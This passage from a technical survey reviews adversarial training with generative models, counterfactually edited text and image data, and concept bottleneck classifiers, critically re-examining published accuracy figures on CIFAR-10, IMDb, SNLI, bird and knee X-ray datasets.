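Here $s$ and $t$ are neural networks. Because $x_1$ passes through unchanged, anyone with the output can compute $s(x_1)$ and $t(x_1)$ again and recover $x_2$ exactly:

$$x_2 = \big(y_2 - t(y_1)\big) \odot e^{-s(y_1)}$$

A sequence of many such steps, with the parts rearranged between them, can represent a complicated mapping and remain reversible. The training method encodes an image, changes its code either at random or by a three-step gradient search, and decodes the result. The changes don't correspond to named attributes. In one picture of a car, the search obscured the windows, which Yüksel and colleagues interpret as forcing the classifier to learn the car's shape.

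Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, add a pixel perturbation to the output of a flow. If $G$ decodes and $G^{-1}$ encodes, their altered image is

$$x' = G\big(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda\big)+\delta$$

The attack searches for the latent change $\lambda$ and the pixel change $\delta$ together. The training method also blends pairs of training images before the attack, and trains the classifier to divide its prediction between the two labels in the same proportion as the images. The order matters because an average of two attacked images is not necessarily a strong attack on the blend.

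### Gains in clean accuracy

Yüksel and colleagues compared their method on CIFAR-10 with other forms of augmentation, including Cutout, which hides a square of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They used either all the labelled images or only 5% of them.

| Training | Accuracy with all images | Accuracy with 5% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with crops and flips | 95.2% | 64.1% |
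| Mixup | 95.9% | 73.4% |
| Cutout | 96.0% | 66.8% |
| On-manifold attacks, VAE-GAN | 94.2% | 58.9% |
| Random latent changes, flow | 96.3% | 70.1% |
| Adversarial latent changes, flow | 96.6% | 80.4% |

With all the images, most of the gain comes from the flow, and the search adds only 0.3 points over random latent changes. With 5% of the images, the search adds about ten points. The VAE-GAN lowered accuracy in both cases, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because its generator was trained without crops and flips. When the team removed crops and flips from every method, the VAE-GAN came within half a point of ordinary training, and the adversarial flow method was still more than eight points better.

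The large gain with few labels may depend on extra data. In a similar experiment on Fashion-MNIST, the team trained the generator on the full dataset even when the classifier was trained on only a small part. If they did the same on CIFAR-10, the flow learned from 47,500 images that the ordinary classifier was not trained on.

Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the manifold argument. They trained classifiers on 5% of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and ordinary training reached 81.2% accuracy. Adversarial changes from a flow trained on SVHN raised this to 86.9%, but changes from a flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, raised it to 90.5%. The second flow was not trained on house numbers, so it is very unlikely to have modelled their manifold better. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that a flow's exact reversibility also helps with images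 unlike its training data. If so, the benefit may come largely from varied changes that stay near the original image, whether or not they follow the manifold.

The gains with StyleGAN were smaller. Poursaeed and colleagues found that clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN, from 95.7% to 96.2% for the gender label on faces, and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. Each gain is small enough to be chance variation between training runs, but accuracy rose in all three cases. A comparison with a classifier trained on the same number of unaltered StyleGAN pictures would show how much the search contributes. Poursaeed and colleagues also found that training on images from an older generative attack, by Yang Song and colleagues, lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets, so using a generator doesn't guarantee an improvement.

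Lau and colleagues report the highest figure on CIFAR-10, 96.9%, which they obtained without the pixel perturbation, using only the latent changes and the blending. The version with pixel perturbations, which they present as their robust classifier, has a clean accuracy of 83.2%.

### Gains on new domains

To test performance on a different dataset, Poursaeed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish cars from cats in LSUN and applied it to ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet, but also from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN. The gap barely changed, which suggests that the classifier improved slightly overall, with no particular gain in handling new conditions.

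Lau and colleagues found a much larger improvement on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 74.3% with ordinary training and 84.6% with theirs. Most of this improvement doesn't require a generator, since training against pixel perturbations with a limited overall length ($\ell_2$) reached 83.4%. For the CIFAR-10-C test they trained yet another network, with a pixel limit of 1/255 instead of the usual 8/255. Their best results for clean accuracy, corruptions and attacks therefore come from three different networks.

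### Gains against attacks

These methods use the generator only during training. At test time the classifier receives the image directly, so an attack that uses the classifier's gradients covers the whole defence. Defences that first clean each image with a generative model are harder to test, because an attack that leaves out the cleaning step can make them look stronger than they are.

Training on latent changes alone does little against pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues computed new attacks against each trained network and found that on-manifold training left pixel robustness unchanged. Yüksel and colleagues tested their classifiers only against latent attacks. Under their three-step search, accuracy was 58.8% after ordinary training, 36.2% after pixel training and 76.4% after adversarial latent training. They do not state whether they recomputed the attack for each classifier, but the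 results suggest they did, since images computed against the ordinary network should have lowered that network's accuracy most. Three steps is still a weak test, and the latent-trained classifier had trained against the same attack. The poor result for pixel training matches what Hsiung and colleagues found for combined colour, light and rotation changes.

Poursaeed and colleagues make the bolder claim that training with StyleGAN protects a classifier against attacks it was not trained on. They compare their LSUN classifier with others, including one trained with perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which uses a neural network's measure of visual similarity to limit how much an image can be changed.

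| Test | StyleGAN training | Pixel training | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.5% | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| StyleGAN attack | 78.4% | 6.3% | 18.3% |
| Pixel attack | 39.4% | 56.7% | 40.1% |
| Spatial distortion | 47.8% | 5.1% | 46.3% |
| Recolouring | 52.3% | 37.9% | 42.5% |
| Perceptual attack | 28.9% | 2.8% | 30.1% |

They report an average of 42.1% on unseen attacks for their method and 36.5% for PAT. But the two averages cover different attacks, because each omits the one used in training. PAT's average includes the StyleGAN attack, on which it did badly. On the three attacks that neither method used in training, the averages are 46.5% and 43.0%, and the difference comes almost entirely from recolouring. The StyleGAN-trained classifier has a larger advantage in clean accuracy, where it leads PAT by 17 points.

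A pixel robustness of 39.4% with no loss of clean accuracy would be remarkable, and it conflicts with what Stutz and colleagues found. The changes to StyleGAN's noise inputs may explain part of the difference, because these changes alter fine detail much as pixel attacks do. However, Poursaeed and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the attacks against the retrained classifier. If they reused old attack images, the figures could be far too high, as they were for Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50. The comparison also omits the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the unseen attacks, so it does not show how much the training helped.

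The tests by Lau and colleagues are more informative, because they include AutoAttack and several of the unforeseen attacks proposed by Daniel Kang and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of pixel training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its altered copy. Dual manifold training uses both pixel attacks and latent attacks computed with a GAN. The elastic attack warps the image locally, and the JPEG attack alters its compressed form.

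| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | 84.2% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 26.7% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 48.9% | 54.7% | 32.6% | 22.7% |
| Dual manifold | 82.8% | 34.1% | 56.7% | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| Joint space | 83.2% | 47.6% | 59.7% | 30.0% | 23.2% |

Joint-space training did better than plain pixel training under every attack but lowered clean accuracy by one point. A larger pixel limit alone does not explain the gain. Doubling the limit in plain pixel training gave about the same AutoAttack score, 47.3%, but cut clean accuracy to 68.9%. The advantage over TRADES is doubtful, since TRADES did better under AutoAttack and the JPEG attack, and the two methods' overall averages differ by 0.12 points.

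The choice of generator mattered more. When Lau and colleagues replaced the flow with a GAN and left out the blending, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 76.4% on clean images and from 59.7% to 39.4% under the elastic attack. The GAN reconstructs images imperfectly, so the classifier trained on images that differed from real ones even before the attack.

None of the attacks in that table makes a change as easy to name as a new colour or a pair of glasses. Lau and colleagues came closer with adversarial fog and snow, which they tested on ImageNet pictures that StyleGAN had reconstructed, so every picture lay on the generator's manifold. Joint-space training reached 32.7% accuracy under fog and 57.2% under snow, compared with 19.8% and 46.4% for pixel training. On the same dataset, dual manifold training reached a clean accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 74.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, whose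 photographs the GAN could not reproduce exactly, dual manifold training lost 12 points of clean accuracy. The benefit that Stutz and colleagues predicted therefore appeared on images from the generator but not on real photographs.

### Generated images as extra training data

A generative model can also help without any search, by supplying more training images. Stutz and colleagues found that pixel training on FONTS matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training with 1.5 to 2 times as much data, which suggests why extra images help robust training. Diffusion models suit this purpose because their images are realistic and varied.

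Much of the evidence for this use concerns only pixel perturbations. *ADBM* (2024) showed that generated images do not make a network robust to every kind of pixel perturbation, so there is little reason to expect them to protect it against a worst-case change of colour or pose. *StyleAT* (2026) tests semantic changes, but its training also includes pixel perturbations.

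## Training on edits made by people and by image generators

In most of the training described so far, a program chose the altered inputs by their effect on the classifier. People can also choose an alteration for its meaning, without using the classifier. A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an input and leaves the rest as it was. Moving a photographed cow from a pasture to a beach keeps the correct label, while rewriting a film review from praise to complaint changes it. Engineers train on such edits to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it.

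### A dataset of four reviews

Suppose a training set has only two film reviews, one praising a romantic film and one criticising a horror film. An editor adds two more. In the table, $g$ is the genre, $s$ is the opinion and $y$ is the label.

| Review | $g$ | $s$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "a great romantic film" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Original: "a dull horror film" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edited: "a dull romantic film" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
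| Edited: "a great horror film" | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A classifier that uses only the genre gets both originals right, but it gets only two of all four reviews right because the genre contradicts the label in the other two. A linear classifier that computes $w_g g + w_s s$ fits the originals perfectly whenever its weights add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are ½ each. On all four reviews, the only perfect fit is $w_g = 0$ and $w_s = 1$.

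Either kind of edit can produce the last two rows. An editor gets "a dull romantic film" by changing the opinion in the first review, which flips the label, or by changing the genre in the second, which keeps it. To make edits that keep the label, the editor must first identify a spurious feature, so these edits don't address spurious features nobody has noticed. An edit that flips the label breaks the correlation between the label and every feature the editor left unchanged, including features nobody has noticed, but the editor must change everything that determines the label.

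### Film reviews rewritten by people

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people $0.65 per review to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The editors had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some swapped adjectives or hinted at sarcasm, and one raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Each rewrite took about five minutes. The resulting training set had 1,707 originals and one rewritten version of each.

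A simple linear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM) trained only on the originals correctly labelled 80.0% of other original reviews but only 51.0% of rewritten ones, which is chance level. The accuracy of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, dropped only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

The mixed training set is twice as large as the originals alone, so it might help only because it is larger. Kaushik and colleagues therefore compared it with an equally large set of about 3,400 unedited reviews.

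| Test set | SVM, ordinary | SVM, mixed | BERT, ordinary | BERT, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| IMDb, rewritten | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The large gains on rewritten reviews are expected because the mixed set contains the same kind of edits. The last three rows are better evidence because nobody edited those texts. Across five types of classifier and these three sources, training on the mixed set gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons. It lowered the scores of the two classifiers in the table by less than two points on original IMDb reviews.

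This comparison equalises the number of examples but not the effort needed to produce them. IMDb already had 25,000 labelled training reviews, which required no rewriting. BERT trained on 19,000 of them reached 93.2% on original reviews, but Kaushik and colleagues don't report how it did on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp. Thousands more unedited reviews might have brought the same gains as the edited ones.

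### Edits against new sentence pairs

The advantage disappeared in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Kaushik and colleagues collected edits for this task too, expanding about 1,700 original pairs to 8,300. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on either this set or 8,300 unedited pairs from the same source. They then tested it on MNLI, which covers more varied kinds of text.

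The edited set gave better accuracy than the 1,700 originals alone but no better than the ordinary set, so the edits helped no more than the same number of new pairs. A likely reason is that an edited sentence repeats most of the original. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues also cite a study by Daniel Khashabi and colleagues, who found that for reading comprehension, edits worked about as well as new questions, or worse, when both cost the same.

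Models trained with edits did worse on one test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Words such as "not" already tend to accompany contradictions in ordinary data, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the editors strengthened this association.

### Edits that leave out decisive features

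Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on edits can fail. (This is Nitish Joshi, who did not work on the face-editing attacks.) In their example, the premise describes a lady beside her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Only the verb differs between the two hypotheses, so a model trained on such pairs can learn to ignore every other word. It may then accept a hypothesis about *three* children, even though the premise describes two.

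They formalise this with a linear model. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The decisive features $x_r$ are spread around $y\mu_r$, and the spurious features $x_s$ around $y\mu_s$. Ordinary training uses both because both predict the label. An ideal edit flips the label and moves the decisive features by $-2y\mu_r$, to the centre of the other class, but leaves $x_s$ unchanged. When the originals and their edits are combined, half the examples with each label have the spurious features of the opposite class, and least-squares training gives $x_s$ a weight of zero.

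If the editors change only some of the decisive features, the ones they neglect look exactly like $x_s$ and also get a weight of zero. The model stops using the spurious features but loses part of the real signal too. Let $a$ be the share of the decisive signal that the editors change, measured as $\|\mu_{r1}\|^2/\|\mu_r\|^2$, where $\mu_{r1}$ belongs to the edited features. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from the output of an ideal model, on test data where $x_s$ is unrelated to the label. When $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ have length 1 and all the noise has variance 1, they state that editing does more harm than good if $a$ is below about 0.77. Working from their definitions gives a different threshold:

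$$\text{error without edits}=\frac{1}{6},\qquad \text{error with edits}=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

The two are equal at $a = 0.5$. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but the argument holds with either one.

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 sentence pairs, half original and half edited, and the comparison set had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns give accuracy on three types of test edit.

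| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace short phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on examples with inserted words improved performance on that type of edit but reduced it on others, as the account predicts. Training on replaced phrases did little harm, probably because phrase replacement covers many kinds of change. The pattern was weaker in a question-answering task, where training on replaced words worked better than training on ordinary data for all five types of test edit. Neglected features are therefore a problem in some datasets but not in all.

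Joshi and He found that including more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, even with the training set kept at 1,400 pairs. Edited pairs beat ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples, which suggests that further edits mostly repeated the same few types. Edits also helped less with a stronger starting model. Edited and ordinary pairs gave BERT about the same accuracy on MNLI (60.2% and 59.7%), but RoBERTa did worse with edited pairs (70.0% against 73.8%).

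Using several editors per text might supply some of the missing variety. Kaushik and colleagues had two people rewrite each film review, and on average the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. The final dataset kept one of the two versions, chosen at random. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) instead used a language model to make larger, looser changes to reviews. Training on these edits improved sentiment classification on similar text and text from other sources, and in some settings worked better than training on the human edits.

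### Finding failures with edited photographs

Editing a photograph by hand takes skill, so most work on images uses a generator that follows text instructions. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole process to find a classifier's weaknesses. One model captions a test photograph, and a language model changes one aspect of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. A filter removes caption edits that are too close in meaning to the class name, since these might change the label. A diffusion model then alters the photograph to match the new caption, keeping as much of the original as it can, and a second filter discards pictures that don't reflect the edit well.

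The researchers made 781 edited pictures from 15 ImageNet classes in which classifiers are known to rely on context. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points on four networks, with ResNet-50 dropping from 79.9% to 74.0%. Regenerating the photographs without an edit changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the diffusion model's artefacts alone don't explain the drop. Changing the background had the largest effect. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not one pulled by schnauzers, perhaps because its training data shows few schnauzers pulling sleds.

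Wrong labels could explain more of the drop in accuracy than Prabhu and colleagues allow. Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95%. ResNet-50 would have classified about 80% of the remaining 5% correctly before the edit, so they could account for up to 4 of the 5.8 percentage points it lost. In one picture labelled "space bar", the edit replaced the typewriter with a stapler, which removed the space bar. Classes with many edited pictures, such as "swimming cap", also count more in the edited set than in the original. Individual findings, such as the dog sled, are therefore more useful than the average drop.

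### Retraining on edited photographs

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) uses edited pictures to correct the classifier, whereas Prabhu and colleagues only found failures. For each picture, a generator produces a counterfactual edit meant to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher, either a person or a program, checks what changed. If the decisive feature is still the same, the edited picture joins the training set with the original label. If the decisive feature has changed, the method discards the edited picture, because the classifier's new answer may be right. Dreossi and colleagues built a similar loop for car detection, but their renderer supplied the label, so no teacher had to check it.

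*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) tries several teachers. An automatic one uses a mask $M$, which is +1 where the decisive features are and −1 elsewhere. For an original $x$ and an edit $\tilde{x}$, it computes

$$\langle |x-\tilde{x}|,\, M\rangle$$

A positive result means most of the change falls on decisive features. As a control, another teacher accepts or rejects pictures at random. Any gain with this teacher comes from more varied pictures, so only the additional gain with a real teacher comes from the real teacher's judgement. Studies of edited images need this kind of control for the same reason that Kaushik and colleagues needed 3,400 ordinary reviews.

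Gains can be large where the spurious feature is strong. In the WaterBirds dataset, water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that its method beat ordinary training by 12% in worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. WaterBirds was built to have this correlation, so the gain would probably be smaller on a dataset with a weaker one.

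Tests on photographs of real bad weather give less encouraging results. Yin and colleagues used their diffusion model to add rain, fog, snow and darkness to clear street scenes, then trained two segmentation networks on the edited scenes. The table shows the networks' overlap scores.

| Training | HRNet, clear | HRNet, bad weather | SegFormer, clear | SegFormer, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
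| Ordinary | 70.5 | 41.5 | 67.9 | 47.0 |
| With diffusion edits | 65.8 | 46.7 | 63.5 | 51.0 |
| With ISSA, an older generator's styles | 70.3 | 50.1 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| On labelled bad-weather photographs | not given | 65.9 | not given | 63.6 |

Training on the edits raised scores by four to five points in bad weather and lowered them by about as much in clear weather. The gain closed between a fifth and a quarter of the gap to training on real bad-weather photographs. ISSA, which mixes styles with a StyleGAN generator, did better in bad weather and lost almost nothing in clear weather, so training on edits does not have to reduce clear-weather performance. Yin and colleagues point out that they designed their edits for testing, not for training.

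### The same number of real photographs

In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared training on equal numbers of generated and real images. They generated pictures for five classification tasks with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on the LAION-2B collection, and searched LAION-2B itself for real pictures of the same classes. They then trained CLIP, a widely used image model, on one set or the other.

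In a task that involved identifying aircraft models, training on 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while training on the same number of real images raised it to 82.7%. Generated images did not beat an equal number of real ones in any of the five tasks, and on ImageNet they sometimes lowered accuracy. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to blur and other artefacts, and partly to wrong details in the features that distinguish classes.

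These pictures came from text alone, whereas an edit starts from a real photograph and should keep more of its detail. Edits can also show combinations that a search would rarely find, such as schnauzers pulling a sled. Geng and colleagues suggest that generated pictures may be most useful for combinations missing from the generator's training data. Their results suggest that collecting real examples is better when they are easy to find.

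### Faulty edits and traces of the generator

A wrong label does more lasting damage in training than in a test, because the classifier learns it. If an edit removes the space bar and leaves a picture of a stapler still labelled "space bar", the classifier learns to apply that label to staplers. Edits can also change more than intended. When Prabhu and colleagues asked an image generator to make the woman in a picture labelled "miniskirt" "middle-aged", it changed her clothes as well. Training on many such edits could replace one spurious association with another.

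*DDB* (2025) edits selected regions of photographs to create rare combinations, then removes bad results using an ordinarily trained classifier's predictions and a measure of which pixels influenced those predictions. This filter, like the loss filter of Yin and colleagues, may discard useful pictures, because the classifier has the bias that the edits should correct. Some faulty edits may be tolerable, though. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) trained a model to match pictures with captions, and keeping only the edits that people had labelled correctly made little difference on data from other sources. Faulty edits may do more harm to a classifier with a few closely related classes.

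Even correctly labelled edits can fail if the classifier can recognise them as edits. In the four-review dataset, let $t$ be +1 for an original and −1 for an edited review. Every row then satisfies

$$y = g\,t$$

A classifier that detects editing can therefore label all four reviews correctly without using the opinion. It predicts the label from the genre for originals and reverses that prediction for edits. On new, unedited reviews it would rely entirely on genre, as if the training set contained no edits. A neural network can learn this rule, but a linear classifier can't, because the rule requires multiplying two features.

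Kaushik and colleagues raised this concern about their own data, and BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. BERT's higher accuracy on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggests that it didn't mainly use this shortcut. Image generators may leave clearer traces, such as blur or odd textures, than human writers do. One precaution is to pass the unedited training photographs through the generator too, as Prabhu and colleagues did with their test photographs, so that the traces appear in both groups.

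Traces of the generator can also inflate test scores. Yin and colleagues report that training on their edits raised the score of Mask2Former, another segmentation network, from 87.5 to 91.8 on the Pascal VOC dataset. But elsewhere they give 87.5 as the score on pictures regenerated by the diffusion model, and 88.1 as the score on the real photographs. If the test pictures were regenerated, part of the gain may have come from the network getting used to the generator. AugMix, which combines simple distortions and needs no generator, reached 91.6 in the same comparison.

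## How a network is built to report attributes with its label

The training methods above change what a classifier learns from, but the classifier still outputs a single label. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia also wanted networks to return more than a label, and reporting attributes is one way to do this. The main design choice is whether the network computes its label from the attributes or only reports them alongside the label.

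### Attributes in earlier computer vision

Attribute prediction is older than most of the deep networks described so far. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. The accompanying dataset, described in ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table of 85 attribute values for each kind. Classifiers learn the attributes from pictures of some of the animals. Given a picture of a new kind of animal, the system predicts its attributes and finds the closest matching row in the table.

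In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) built a system that describes objects as well as naming them. They collected labels for 64 attributes, such as "has wheel", "furry" and "cylindrical", on about 12,000 objects of 20 kinds. They trained one classifier per attribute to predict it from the picture, and another to name the object from those predictions. The system could also report that a bird had no visible beak, or describe an object it could not name as having wheels and wood.

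A cat and a dog can share all 64 named attributes, so these attributes alone did not identify every object. Even with the true attribute values, a simple classifier identified only 74% of the objects correctly. Farhadi and colleagues therefore added 1,000 attributes without names, each learned from a random split such as cats against dogs. They also found that a classifier can learn the wrong property. Wheels and metal usually occurred together in their training pictures (a correlation of 0.71), so a "wheel" classifier could succeed by detecting metal. On new pictures, where the true correlation was 0.17, the predictions of the wheel and metal classifiers still had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between predictions fell to 0.28 when they used only image features that separate, for example, cars with visible wheels from cars without.

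### Parallel heads and bottlenecks

In a modern network, shared layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$. A parallel attribute head is an extra output layer that predicts the attributes from these features, next to the layer $f$ that predicts the label. If $c_j$ is the true value of attribute $j$ and $a_j$ is the part of the head that predicts it, training minimises

$$L_Y\big(f(h(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(a_j(h(x)),\,c_j\big)$$

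where $L_Y$ is the loss on the label, $L_C$ is the loss on an attribute and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. The attributes influence the shared features during training, but the label does not depend on the attribute predictions. Such a network can return "stop sign" together with a high score for "triangular", and correcting the attribute leaves the label unchanged.

A concept bottleneck model removes the direct route. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

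$$\hat{y}=f(g(x))$$

where $g$ maps the image to $k$ attribute scores and $f$ maps those scores to a label. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one of its layers to have one unit per attribute and add a loss that ties each unit to its attribute. The training images need attribute labels, but new images do not.

They compared three ways of training the two functions:

- **Independent training** fits $g$ to the true attributes and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the label from the true attributes: $\min_g \sum L_C(g_j(x),c_j)$ and $\min_f \sum L_Y(f(c),y)$.
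- **Sequential training** fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to its predictions: $\min_f \sum L_Y(f(\hat g(x)),y)$.
- **Joint training** fits both at once: $\min_{f,g}\sum\big[L_Y(f(g(x)),y)+\lambda\sum_j L_C(g_j(x),c_j)\big]$.

With sequential training, $f$ can adapt to the common mistakes of $g$, for example by giving less weight to an attribute that $g$ often misses. Joint training also lets the attribute scores move away from the true values when that improves the label prediction. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network.

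### A bird with one wrong attribute

Suppose a model predicts whether a bird has a black body ($c_1$), red on the wing ($c_2$) and a crest ($c_3$), and assigns it to one of three species. A crow has the values (1, 0, 0), a male red-winged blackbird (1, 1, 0) and a male cardinal (0, 1, 1). The label rule $f$ computes one score per species and picks the species with the highest score.

In one photograph of a red-winged blackbird, feathers hide most of the red patch, and $g$ returns (0.9, 0.2, 0.1).

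| Species | Rule | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | $2c_1-2c_2$ | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Red-winged blackbird | $2c_1+2c_2-2c_3-1$ | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Cardinal | $c_2+2c_3$ | 0.4 | 1.2 |

When the scores are converted into probabilities in the usual way, the model's label is "crow", with a probability of 49%. A birdwatcher who notices the red patch replaces 0.2 with 1, a step called an intervention. The model then recomputes the scores in the last column and changes its label to "red-winged blackbird", with a probability of 76%.

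An intervention changes a number inside the model and nothing in the world, so an attribute can be useful without causing the label. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help predict arthritis even if it doesn't cause it. However, interventions can only correct attributes on the list. A raven and a crow have the same three values, so correcting those values could not help the model distinguish them.

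### Results on birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Non-expert crowdworkers had labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes. They often disagreed, such as on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so the team took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. As a result, all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels, whatever each photograph shows.

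The other dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The label is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the ten attributes include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use these attributes to grade the severity, so the task suits a bottleneck unusually well.

The bird columns below give the share of wrong answers. The X-ray columns give root mean square errors, with the attributes rescaled so that always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

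| Network | Birds: label | Birds: attributes | X-rays: grade | X-rays: attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Bottleneck, joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |
| Parallel attribute head | 16.2% | not given | 0.425 | not given |

The ordinary network has no attribute outputs, so the team trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the attributes from its internal features.

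Koh and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks match ordinary networks in accuracy. This is a fair summary of the X-ray results but overstates the bottlenecks' accuracy on birds, where the sequential model made 39% more label errors than the ordinary network and the joint model made 14% more. The parallel head made the fewest errors on birds. On X-rays, it achieved about two thirds of the bottleneck's improvement over the ordinary network, so much of that improvement probably comes from training on attribute labels rather than from making the network predict the label from the attributes alone.

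A bird attribute error of 3.4% means about four wrong attributes per picture. A typical bird has only about one in ten of the attributes, so a model that always answered "absent" would be wrong about 10% of the time, hardly worse than the probes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, avoids this problem. It was 0.92 for the bottlenecks and 0.77 for the probes.

Independent and sequential training fit $g$ in the same way, so they should predict attributes equally well, and the sequential model tied for the best result on X-ray grades. The table does not support the claims by Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, that independent training gives the best attribute accuracy and that sequential training combines the drawbacks of the other two schemes.

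On X-rays, a bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified linear model, in which the image has $d$ values, and the attributes and the label contain random noise. Let $r$ be the variance of the noise in the attributes divided by the variance of the noise in the label. With a lot of training data, the bottleneck's avoidable error, as a fraction of the ordinary model's, is at most

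$$\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

For 10 attributes, 1,000 input values and $r=0.1$, this is $0.11/1.1$, or one tenth. If the attributes are as noisy as the label, the ratio rises to about one half. The result assumes that the label depends on the image only through the attributes, which is closer to true for arthritis grades than for 200 bird species. The bottleneck had no such advantage on birds.

### Correcting attributes by hand

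Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting the model by replacing predicted attributes with the values in the dataset. Correcting the two most useful attributes cut the error in the X-ray grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its $f$ had learned from true values. In a joint model with a small $\lambda$, the corrections slightly increased the error, because the model's attribute scores had moved so far from the true values that $f$ could not use the true values properly.

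Good attribute predictions don't guarantee that interventions will work. When the team replaced the small network $f$ with a linear rule, accuracy before intervention stayed about the same but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

Interventions are harder to make on the bird data. In the sequential and joint models, $f$ reads logits, which are unbounded scores that another function converts to probabilities. A logit of 3 corresponds to 95%, and no finite logit corresponds to exactly 100%, so a person cannot simply enter a 1 to mark an attribute as present. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th or 5th percentile of its values in the training data. Another joint model, whose $f$ read probabilities, responded better to corrections, but its label error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that read logits.

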